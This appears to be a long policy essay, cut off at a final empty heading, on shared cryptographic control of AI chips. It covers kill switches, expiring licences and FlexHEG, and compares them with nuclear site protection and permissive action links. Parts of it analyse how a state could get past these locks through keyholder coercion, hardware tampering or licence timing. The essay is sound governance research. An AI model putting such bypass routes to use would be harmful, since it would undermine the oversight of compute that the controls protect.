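# Is the delay from shared control of AI compute worth having?

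## Shared control of AI compute and why it only delays a state

AI compute is the specialised hardware that trains and runs AI systems. It consists of chips called accelerators, mostly designed by Nvidia, which operators wire together in data centres by the tens of thousands. In the last few years, researchers have been working out how to put large amounts of it under shared control. *Governed compute* means chips that run, or run fully, only while certain parties permit it. Under *multi-keyholder control*, several independent parties hold cryptographic keys, and a set number of them must agree before anyone can use the chips or the AI models that run on them. The aim is that no government or company can use the hardware alone.

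Every data centre stands in some country, and that country's government has police to seize it and engineers with time to work on its locks. The designers of these locks do not promise that they would hold against a state for ever. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets a lower standard, which is that getting round the lock should cost more than it gains for most actors in most circumstances. A government bent on seizing power unlawfully is an exception. The lock only delays such a government, so its value depends on what other people manage to do in the meantime.

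Shared control locks the hardware because chips are easier to restrict than data or algorithms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that its holder can keep from others. Very few firms can make the best chips. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them affects few other chips.

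Control of AI compute could matter a great deal in a seizure of power. Someone who takes over a country today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and the officials who run the payroll, and AI could do part of their work instead. O'Gara and colleagues mention surveillance that strengthens autocracies, and automation that leaves people dependent on corporations and governments. Aarne and Petrie (2025) go further in a footnote to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they say that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those AI systems has de facto control of the country. No military is like that today, but in a country that had one, control of the data centres would matter about as much as command of the army.

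### Counting keys

Under a *k-of-n rule*, any k of n keyholders can together authorise an action, and fewer than k cannot. With a three-of-five rule, for example, any three of five keyholders can authorise use. The chip stores a public key for each of the five. A keyholder consents by signing a message with the matching private key, and the chip checks the signature using the public key, so the private key can stay with the keyholder. In the routine that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the chip discards duplicates and signatures from parties not on its list, checks the rest, and accepts once it has counted enough valid signatures.

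When k of n parties must sign, n − k + 1 refusals block an action. That is three refusals under a three-of-five rule, four under six-of-nine, and one when all nine must sign. Raising k therefore makes it harder to force an action through, but it also lets fewer parties block one.

A high k can make a design look safer than it is, because k is the number of keys required, whether or not the keyholders are independent. If three of the five keyholders live in one capital under one police force, the rule offers little protection against whoever commands that force. Petrie and Aarne also allow an approved update to change the list of approvers. This is useful when membership changes, but anyone who gathers enough signatures once could rewrite the rule for the future.

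### Nine founders, or every approver

In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, published one concrete design for shared control, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone, and half the computing power would be on its territory.

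Two devices are meant to stop the largest member from taking the result for itself. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to *kill switches*, which let a keyholder stop compute that would otherwise keep running. The project would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and divide the parts among the founders. Nobody could open them unless two thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. For both devices, MacAskill gives the example of the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

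Washington would need five other governments to open the weights, but American negotiators would surely notice that six of the other eight could open them without Washington. A takeover on American soil would yield only half the compute, even if no one switched off any chips, because the rest is in countries where other founders control physical access. Splitting the weights protects a model only if it is still closed when the takeover comes. If the founders have already opened it for use, which is the purpose of building it, a copy is running and the split no longer protects it.

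MacAskill presents all this as work in progress, says the specifics are "almost certainly off-base", and includes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

The other design puts the lock on the chips themselves. The British research funder ARIA commissioned the proposal, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Each accelerator would get a guarantee processor, which checks what the accelerator is doing against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure, which shows tampering or disables the chip in response. In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe, a change to the rules takes effect only if every approver signs it. The approvers would be a small set of major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the processor at assembly. Each update expires after a set period, for example three months, and the first versions might last only one. An onboard clock tracks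 this, and the device locks down if no new update arrives in time, although extensions and fallback rules could soften this.

Aarne and Petrie also consider k-of-n voting. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could collude to write rules against them. Giving every state a veto helps guard against one state acting alone, since a single honest government can refuse to sign. But the refusal doesn't affect a chip until its current permission runs out.

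### Eighty days of free use

An *operating licence* is a signed digital permission that lets a chip run for a set time or amount of work and then expires. A flexHEG update with a three-month life serves the same purpose. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version. Each licence is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, and a serial number to prevent reuse. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under seven days at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre chip.

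A kill switch acts at once, but its signal has to reach the chips, and a state that has seized them controls the building and the cables. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) relies on expiring licences instead, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected and in unknown places. Chips lock without a signal when their licence expires, but they keep working until then, even if the keyholders learn of the seizure much earlier.

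Suppose that the keyholders sign a 90-day licence on 1 January 2027 and that a government seizes the data centre ten days later.

| Date | Licence only | Kill switch, signal arrives | Kill switch, signal blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January (day 0) | Keyholders sign for 90 days | Chips run under a standing permission | Chips run under a standing permission |
| 11 January (day 10) | Government seizes the site; chips keep running | Government seizes the site; a keyholder sends the signal and chips stop | Government seizes the site and cuts it off; chips keep running |
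| 1 April (day 90) | Chips lock after 80 days of free use | Chips have been off since the signal arrived | Chips still run, with no date on which they stop |

Eighty days is a long time in AI development. Petrie and Aarne cite the 56-day training run of V3, a leading model when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in late 2024. The government does not have to defeat any controls during those 80 days, because the keyholders gave their consent in advance to the operator it later replaced by force.

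This complicates the claim that a lock delays a state. A *bypass* is any way of using governed compute without the keyholders' free consent, and the *delay* is the time between a state's decision to take the compute and its first effective unauthorised use. If a long licence is in force, the delay may be only the time it takes to drive to the data centre, because the chips keep running until the licence expires. Any interruption comes after that. If the licence has R days left at the seizure, and the state needs B days from the seizure to get past the lock, the chips stand idle for B − R days, or for none if B is smaller than R. With R at 80 and B at 120, they are idle for 40 days, from 1 April to 11 May, but with B at 60 they run without interruption.

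A government can gain even more time by seizing the chips the day after a renewal. Keyholders could reduce this advantage by staggering the licences so that some expire every day. No date would then be especially good for a seizure, and the average chip would have 45 days left whenever the government moved. Keyholders could also shorten the licences. Petrie's 2025 design uses licences valid for days, long enough to restore a broken connection to the authoriser. With weekly licences instead of quarterly ones, the same 120-day bypass would leave the chips idle for at least 113 days. Shorter licences mean more work for operators, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, and more chances for a compliant data centre to be shut down by accident.

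How long chips can run without new permission also depends on how the licence measures use. A licence that counts cycles instead of days has no fixed end date, because an idle chip keeps its allowance. Stockpiled licences also extend the period, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that old licences are spent before issuing more. However, both of Petrie's designs erase the current allowance when the chip loses power, so a government that unplugged the machines to move them somewhere safer would need new permission to restart them.

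### Past the lock

A government can get past shared control in three broad ways: compelling keyholders to sign, defeating the protection in the hardware, or using other chips. Published estimates of how long any of these would take are limited, and none covers what a policymaker would want to know.

None of these designs includes an estimate for coercion, because the difficulty depends on who the keyholders are. Five foreign governments are harder for a state to coerce than five officials whose families live in its capital, and no choice of k makes up for choosing the wrong keyholders.

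Any claim about how long a hardware lock would hold against a government that has openly seized a data centre, whether a month or a year, is a guess. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between attackers who want to avoid discovery and attackers who do not care about it, and such a government is the second kind. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that puts thousands of technical experts on the problem. They say the result would depend on success rates, equipment and the time each chip takes, but they do not estimate the total time. Petrie's 2025 design includes one figure of about a year. It covers one variant of the lock against one kind of attack, so it does not show how long the whole chip would hold. The main adversary in that design is a clandestine private project with a billion dollars, while Petrie calls a state working openly on chips in its possession the "ambitious" threat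 model.

For the third route, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to build the mechanism into all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. Until then, a government may own or commandeer enough ordinary chips to ignore the governed ones, which would make the delay close to nil. Changes to firmware, the low-level code on existing chips, could come much sooner but would protect less well against physical attack. Once governed chips dominate, a state would have to make its own replacements. Aarne and Petrie think this would take long enough to give others a chance to react, though they don't estimate how many months. They note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

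### What exists in late 2026

No group of states holds joint keys to AI chips today. The closest working systems are commercial. Intel sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence, under the name Intel On Demand. According to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, engineers have also shown on Nvidia's H100 chips that the delay in a chip's reply can indicate where it is. This method helps locate chips but does not stop them from running.

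American legislation has taken the tracking approach. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July it was on its way into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November. *Basic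 Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a post from that time by the blogger Laiba Rehman, reports that the committee's text sets a deadline of up to a year after enactment for the main requirement.

Even if this bill passes, it will not create governed compute. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill's supporters agree, and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids such devices. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may construe the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence. A manufacturer could still build one, but the Act would not require it to.

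### What the wait might buy

If a lock does exist and a government has to wait, the delay could give others time to detect the attempt. *Detection time* runs from the start of an attempt until someone able to act knows of it. With licences it has a deadline, because keyholders who have heard nothing by 1 April will sign the renewal as usual. Soldiers at a data centre would be in the news the same day, but a government that already runs the data centre lawfully and quietly changes what it computes may go unnoticed unless inspections or reports from the chips reveal the change.

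Foreign governments could use the delay to react. MacAskill lists what they might threaten to bring the United States into a joint project: withholding chips and the machines that make them, closing their markets, cyberattacks, and even strikes on data centres. They could take the same actions after a takeover, but some would take effect much faster than others. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines does little to a data centre that is already full, and 80 days of free use could be over before the refusal hurt anyone. The delay therefore has to cover both the detection time and the *response time*, which runs from detection until an action that can stop or reverse the attempt takes effect.

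At home, the delay could give people time to refuse or defect. While the chips are idle, a leader still depends on officers, civil servants and the engineers who know the machines, and any of them may decide that the attempt will fail. The free period is especially harmful here because, under a quarterly licence, the leader can use the AI during the weeks when people are choosing sides and loses it only after many of them have chosen.

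The remaining possibility is deterrence, the only one that has to work before a government acts. A government may not try to take control of the chips if it expects them to sit idle for months while the world watches. Aarne and Petrie model this calculation for two rival blocs under a treaty. Deterrence requires the government to believe the delay would last months, but nobody has yet published an estimate of the delay for an open attack by a state.

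## Guarded nuclear sites: detection, delay and response

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have published estimates of delay since the 1970s. They usually measure delay in seconds and have a rule for deciding which seconds count. Much of the method comes from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and it has since spread well beyond the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021), written for the agency's member states, includes material from Sandia's training course.

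A protection system has to detect an intruder, delay the intruder until guards can get there, and respond. Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) explains why the order matters, using a sensor that detects a door opening. The sensor can go off only after the intruder has beaten the lock, so the time the lock held doesn't help the guards unless an earlier sensor had already sent them out. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons sites, still lists "Delay after detection" first among its principles for barriers.

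This is a strict rule for a lock on AI chips. An enclosure that only shows an inspector signs of tampering has the same weakness as the door sensor, because an attacker may have spent weeks on it before anyone starts to respond.

### The last useful alarm

In security engineering, the *critical detection point* is the last point on an intruder's route at which an alarm still gives guards enough time to respond before the intruder finishes the task. If the alarm comes later, the guards can expect to be too late. Sandia's planners assume that the intruder knows this. In their worst case, the intruder avoids detection up to some point on the route, even if that is slow, and then stops hiding and goes as fast as possible.

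Sandia's EASI model (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) calculates the *probability of interruption*, the chance that the guards arrive before the intruder has finished. The arithmetic is simple enough that Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, offered it for programmable pocket calculators.

Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, gives the formula. For each sensor i, P(A<sub>i</sub>) is the chance that it detects the intruder, multiplied by the chance that the message gets through to the guards. P(R|A<sub>i</sub>) is the chance that guards who receive that alarm arrive in time. With n sensors along the route, the probability of interruption is

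P(I) = Q<sub>1</sub> P(A<sub>1</sub>) P(R|A<sub>1</sub>) + Q<sub>2</sub> P(A<sub>2</sub>) P(R|A<sub>2</sub>) + … + Q<sub>n</sub> P(A<sub>n</sub>) P(R|A<sub>n</sub>)

Here Q<sub>i</sub> is the chance that no earlier alarm has reached the guards. Q<sub>1</sub> is 1, and each later Q<sub>i</sub> is (1 − P(A<sub>1</sub>)) × … × (1 − P(A<sub>i−1</sub>)).

To find P(R|A<sub>i</sub>), the analyst subtracts the guards' response time from the time the intruder still needs. The guards arrive in time if the difference is above zero. Both times vary between attempts, and the model treats them as independent and normally distributed, so the probability depends on the average difference and how much it varies.

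*Path Analysis* (2011) is a Sandia training exercise about a saboteur who climbs into a reactor site to blow up plutonium. The attempt takes 320 seconds on average. The guards take an average of 146 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 44 seconds, and 97% of alarms reach them. Each sensor detects the saboteur, if it does, at the end of the task it covers. The first two columns of figures below come from the exercise, and the other three are calculated with the formula.

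| Saboteur's task | Seconds left afterwards | Chance of detection | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Chance that guards are then in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the outer wall | 310 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Run to the reactor compound | 186 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Climb the inner fence | 176 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Run to the reactor building | 164 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
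| Break through the vehicle doors | 104 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Run to the inner door | 90 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Break through the inner door | 45 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Find the plutonium and set explosives | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The products add up to 0.54, the same as the exercise's answer. Nearly all of it comes from the run to the reactor building, which is the critical detection point. An alarm there leaves 164 seconds, 18 more than the guards need on average. An alarm one task later leaves only 104 seconds, and the guards usually arrive too late.

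When the delay left after an alarm exceeds the guards' response time by an average of 18 seconds, the guards still arrive late more than a third of the time, because the margin has a standard deviation of about 51 seconds. A delay that only just exceeds the response time gives them not much better than an even chance of arriving in time.

The exercise then improves the site one step at a time. Cutting the guards' response time to 90 seconds raises the probability of interruption to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the plutonium itself raises it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after that leaves it at 0.99 to two decimal places. If the two minutes had come from a taller outer wall instead, the probability would have stayed at 0.88, because the saboteur climbs that wall before any sensor has acted and none of the "seconds left" would have changed.

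Guards are more likely to stop thieves than saboteurs at the same site. With the original guard response time of 146 seconds, the exercise gives a 0.99 chance of interrupting a theft of reactor fuel, because the thieves have to break through a vault wall and then carry the fuel out. A government that takes over a data centre on its own soil would not face that last delay, because it doesn't need to remove anything.

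### Sixty days

The same subtraction can be done in days. In this invented example, a state needs 60 days to get past the lock on its governed chips. No operating licence is in force, and the chips stay idle until the bypass works. The other keyholders need 50 days from learning of the attempt to take some action that stops it.

If they learn of it on day 1, their action takes effect on day 51 and the state never gets to use the chips. If they learn of it on day 20, their action takes effect on day 70, ten days after the chips start running. The lock is equally strong in both cases. The critical detection point is day 10, and it would move to day 20 if the lock held ten days longer or the response came ten days sooner.

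Real estimates would be less exact. If the bypass time had a standard deviation of 15 days and the response time one of 10, detection on day 1 would stop the state about 69% of the time and detection on day 20 about 29%. The state could also behave like Sandia's worst-case intruder. It might spend the first 40 days secretly learning to break a few chips in a laboratory, and only then send soldiers to the data centre. The keyholders would hear of it at once, but could do little in the 20 days left.

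The state's quickest route would also have to take the full 60 days. Sandia's 1978 report calls this balanced protection, and explains that protecting one area well is pointless if an intruder can get the same result in a poorly protected one. If breaking the hardware takes 60 days but frightening enough keyholders into signing takes a week, the delay is only a week, and a 50-day response would come too late.

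Security engineers would want to know where the 60 came from. The National Nuclear Security Administration, in its slides, instructs designers to time people carrying out the attack and to test the barriers. Thompson and Youchison (2024), in *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security*, recommend testing 3D-printed concrete walls before anyone uses them as barriers, because their resistance to breaching and blast is unknown. A chip lock that has to withstand a state deserves at least the same caution.

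### Three fences at Y-12

According to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 in the early hours of 28 July 2012. Y-12 is a complex in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The protesters reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium and defaced it. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

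The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that the alarms had worked and that the guard force knew immediately that several had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A guard inside the building, right beside where the three trespassers came in, checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow. The trespassers appeared in the picture, but the guard missed them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months.

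The trespassers then beat on the wall with a hammer. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived in the dark without notice. The first officer to drive out stayed in the car to take a phone call and noticed the three trespassers only when they walked up and surrendered. This officer did not draw a weapon and let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor had to secure the scene.

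Y-12 would have looked good by EASI's measures before the intrusion. An assessment in May 2012 indicated a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this, but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. Detection took until well after the first alarm because the people who heard the alarms did not believe them. A senior official thought that false alarms, together with long reliance on temporary measures to make up for broken equipment, might have made the guards complacent.

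Keyholders of AI compute could make the same mistake. An official in The Hague who sees that some chips in Virginia have stopped reporting will have to decide whether someone has seized them or a cable has failed, probably after dozens of earlier alerts caused by bad cables.

Insufficient delay was a smaller part of the failure. The builders had dropped a planned extra barrier before finishing the store in 2008. One official thought the building's other features made it unnecessary, while others said the budget was the reason. The inquiry concluded that such barriers would have complicated or delayed the intrusion, or "perhaps even prevented" it. Given what the guards did with the time they had, the barriers seem more likely to have delayed the protesters than to have stopped them. The protesters stayed outside the store, so the break-in did not test the building itself.

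Improving the guards' response was harder than repairing the cameras. Y-12 repaired the broken camera soon after the break-in. But in October 2012, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* confirmed that someone had compromised the test, including the answers, that inspectors were using to measure the guards' knowledge. POGO reported that a later audit found the site had spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security without a comprehensive method for integrating its systems.

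### When the intruder commands the guards

Despite their failings, the guards at Y-12 were loyal and stronger than the intruders. Both are assumptions in EASI. Sasser assumes a response force that can at least delay the intruder until more guards arrive, and the model does not calculate who wins. Analysts separately estimate the chance that the guards defeat the intruder once they arrive, and multiply it by the probability of interruption. If guards arrive in time 99% of the time and then win 90% of their fights, the system works 89% of the time.

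A state that seizes compute normally commands the guards. The soldiers who would answer the alarm are the ones taking the building, so the second factor and the product are both close to zero, however early the alarm and however long the delay. Nuclear security plans for treacherous insiders, but it treats them as a few people working against a loyal force. It counts the state behind that force as part of the protection. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) opens by calling nuclear security "a national responsibility".

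The response therefore has to come from people the government does not control, either other states or soldiers and officials at home who refuse their orders. Such a response can still fit the model. Bennett and Sasser (1978) say in a footnote to *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* that something other than force may be used, provided it delays the intruder until someone can stop the attempt for good. An embargo that halts the engineers' work would meet this condition, but a diplomatic protest would not.

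Foreign keyholders most resemble the off-site responders on whom some nuclear plants rely. In slides on such plants, Sandia National Laboratories says planners must consider how far away the responders are, whether they are available, whether they know the site, and whether intruders can block their route. A foreign government does worse on each of these, and it also has to decide whether to respond at all. Guards can practise the run to the reactor building until they know it takes 146 seconds. A foreign cabinet might take a week or a year to respond, so its response could come too late even if the delay comfortably exceeds the average response time.

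Keyholders have an advantage over guards because their response can still help if it comes late. Once the saboteur's explosives are in place, late guards are of no use, and their arrival counts for nothing in EASI. But suppose a state's chips start running on day 60 and it wants to train a new model. If the training takes as long as DeepSeek's 56-day run, a response that takes effect on day 70 can still stop it. A state that already has a finished model, however, can start using it on day 60.

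## Permissive action links on American nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s, mainly for weapons it kept in Europe. An intruder with enough time could get past the early ones. Later ones ruin the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tampers with the lock, so it matters much less whether the guards arrive in time.

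### The sentry and the bomb

In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured nuclear sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one airbase, Agnew noticed German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs, with German pilots on call and a young American soldier on guard. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The inspectors saw a similar arrangement in Turkey.

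The advice to shoot the bomb rather than the pilot was sensible, because another pilot could still use an intact bomb, while one with bullet holes in its electronics would probably not work for anyone. PALs eventually served the same purpose without requiring a guard to fire.

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons until war broke out. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) visited more than fifteen sites in eight countries, then wrote to President Kennedy in February 1961. The letter called this custody "fictional" and warned of unauthorised use. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, also worried about coups in the host countries.

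*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), lists enemy countries, terrorists, American troops and allies as the people PALs should stop, and identifies allies as the original reason for them. *The U S Nuclear Presence* (OpEd News, 2020), a reprint of the National Security Archive's research, reports that a 1961 task force under General Partridge had the same priority. The task force thought the safeguards were adequate for weapons under American control, but wanted new steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces.

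Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons for American forces in NATO too. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, had also offered a narrower option, with locks only on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and on the bombs carried by allied alert aircraft. OpEd News suggests that this option may have been rejected because it looked unfair to the allies. The wider order also guarded against an American who went mad or a unit that fired too early in a battle.

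The United States sent nuclear weapons to its allies before fitting them with locks. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that officials told the committee in May that about 1,000 more warheads would go to allied forces in Europe, making roughly 1,580 by July, and that the locks would come later. The officials did not want much publicity about the bombs on alert aircraft until the locks had made American custody "more effective". During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission, which applied Agnew's advice on a larger scale. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that PALs had the highest national priority by March 1963.

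The armed services disliked the idea of permissive action links (PALs). Frank Camm, an army general who had planned for nuclear war in Europe, explained why in a 1987 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Frank Camm, 1987*). Officers felt that the country could trust them, and they feared that a unit cut off from headquarters in a nuclear war would be left with weapons it couldn't fire. Camm thought the convincing argument for PALs was that terrorists might steal a weapon. Troops also came to see that their superiors might move weapons without PALs back to central storage, so a PAL could give a unit better access to its own weapons.

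### From delay to denial

No public source explains exactly how PALs work, though their broad history is clearer. Bellovin did a lot of library research and filed freedom-of-information requests, but still ended up with informed guesses about the mechanism.

| Type of lock | Code | What an intruder faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | The lock blocks a part or circuit that the weapon needs |
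| Category A PAL, for missiles | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch deep inside the weapon |
| Category B PAL, for bombs | 4 digits | A similar switch that crews can work from the cockpit; later models limit wrong tries |
| Category D PAL | 6 digits, with several valid codes | Too many wrong codes, or tampering, disable the weapon |
| Category F PAL | 12 digits | As Category D, with a longer code |

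The first electromechanical PALs relied on being hard to reach. A 1961 memo by Agnew at Los Alamos describes a small coded switch, buried in the weapon, that interrupts the arming circuits. To bypass it, someone would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together. According to Bellovin, some early PALs also had false markings to fool anyone without the manual. These measures would delay an intruder, but one with enough time could defeat them.

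A short code has the same weakness. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations. One early prototype took at least 30 seconds to unlock after it received the right code. If each wrong code also took 30 seconds, a thief could try every combination in about three and a half days.

A limit on wrong tries changes this. Suppose a weapon disables itself after ten wrong codes (the real limit is secret) and only one six-digit code will open it. The thief then has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code, and more time doesn't help. The lock now *denies* use rather than just delaying it, meaning that it leaves the thief with nothing usable however long they keep working.

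Tampering was the harder problem. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, began looking for a way to make the weapon useless if anyone interfered with its PAL, instead of trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the Category D and F designs use it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". If tampering disables the weapon, it has to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly.

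Nuclear weapons near the front needed locks that would stop an enemy from ever using them. A lock that holds for a day or two can be enough at a nuclear site, where guards are nearby and know the way. But the army planned to put nuclear charges in the foundations of bridges, and Camm realised that the enemy might overrun one before permission to fire it arrived. A day's delay would not help then, because American troops would be retreating and the Soviet army could take the charge home to its own weapons laboratories. Bellovin writes that the generals were won over because they could keep weapons near the front without the risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

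The harm was also impossible to undo. If thieves get past a stolen bomb's lock on the second day and guards reach them on the third, the bomb may already have been detonated.

It is hard to judge from outside how well denial would work. Bellovin says only that a bypass of the newest type does not appear to be possible, and hopes that PALs "work as advertised". Public accounts from the 1980s contain a stronger claim, that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. But a disabled weapon still contains its plutonium or uranium, which a state with its own weapons plant could use in a new bomb. Denial would therefore only delay such a state, though for a very long time, while it would probably stop terrorists permanently.

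### Reggan, Cyprus and Incirlik

On 25 April 1961, France set off a nuclear device in the Algerian desert while rebel generals held Algiers. The device had no PAL, and the test has become a standard example of a government detonating a bomb to keep it from rebels. *A Nuclear Coup* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) traces the story mostly to a two-page 1968 article by Donald Brennan, which relied largely on one anonymous participant. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, later spoke to former French officials and concluded that the story was false. Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, compared witnesses' testimony with newer French histories and found that neither version was right.

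The revolt began on the night of 21 April 1961. France was preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan, about 1,500 kilometres from Algiers, and had postponed it until 1 May because the device needed more work. President de Gaulle heard of the coup early on 22 April and decided within hours to bring the test forward. General Challe, who led the coup, telephoned General Thiry, who commanded the tests, and asked him to hold the device back. One of the bomb programme's founders remembered the request as "keep it for us, it will always be useful". The base had one set of orders from Paris and another from Algiers (Jadaliyya, 2022).

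Thiry wavered for about a day. The commander of French forces in the Sahara joined the rebels and pressed him to wait, and some troops on the base openly sympathised with the coup. Thiry fired the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April, in sandy winds that would normally have postponed the test. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier. The device released about a kiloton, though the scientists had expected at least six.

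People still disagree about the motive. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle said in the 1990s that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais finds this convincing, and adds that if de Gaulle had feared a capture, he would have ordered the device destroyed at once. But a leading scientist in the programme wrote that the aim was to clear the site of any bomb. Tertrais concludes that Paris wanted a show of authority, while the people at Reggan were at least partly afraid of losing the device. This explanation fits the evidence best, though it relies heavily on what officials remembered, or chose to remember, thirty years later.

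The rebels probably couldn't have used the device as a weapon. An automatic mechanism was to assemble it in the test tower, some 50 kilometres from where its parts were stored, and it wasn't designed to be moved and set off elsewhere. Officials at the base worried more that the generals would bargain with it. A PAL would not have solved that problem, because rebels can gain leverage by announcing that they have a bomb, even one that doesn't work. Someone who seized a data centre full of locked chips could also bargain with it, especially if its lawful owners badly wanted it back.

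In July 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a Greek-backed coup there. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. The US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the tactical weapons still had no PALs, twelve years after Kennedy's order, and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. According to Bellovin, there was apparently even a stand-off over them between the army and the air force of one of the two countries, though he does not say which. The United States took about two more years to finish installing the PALs. In 1981, half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks, and for years the launch code on American land-based missiles was all zeros.

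On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Outside analysts believed that the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs in underground vaults at Incirlik, an airbase in southern Turkey. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the plotters' jets. The government put down the coup, arrested the base's Turkish commander, and closed the airspace. It also cut off the mains electricity, so the Americans relied on generators for about a week. There is no public sign that anyone tried to reach the bombs.

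If someone had tried to seize the weapons, the American guards would have struggled to get help. First the plotters and then the government controlled the area around the base, and reinforcements would have needed Turkish permission to land or would have had to fight their way in. A lock that held for only a few hours would therefore have helped little.

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* reports no known case since 1945 of an operational nuclear weapon changing hands without authorization. Nor is there a publicly known case of anyone seizing an American weapon and trying to bypass its PAL. Ukraine looked into bypassing the codes on Soviet weapons left on its territory, which may be the closest anyone has come to a real test. The case for PALs therefore rests on their designers' knowledge and laboratory tests. The episodes at Reggan, Cyprus and Incirlik mostly show how people behave when unsure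 who is in charge.

### A bomb and a data centre

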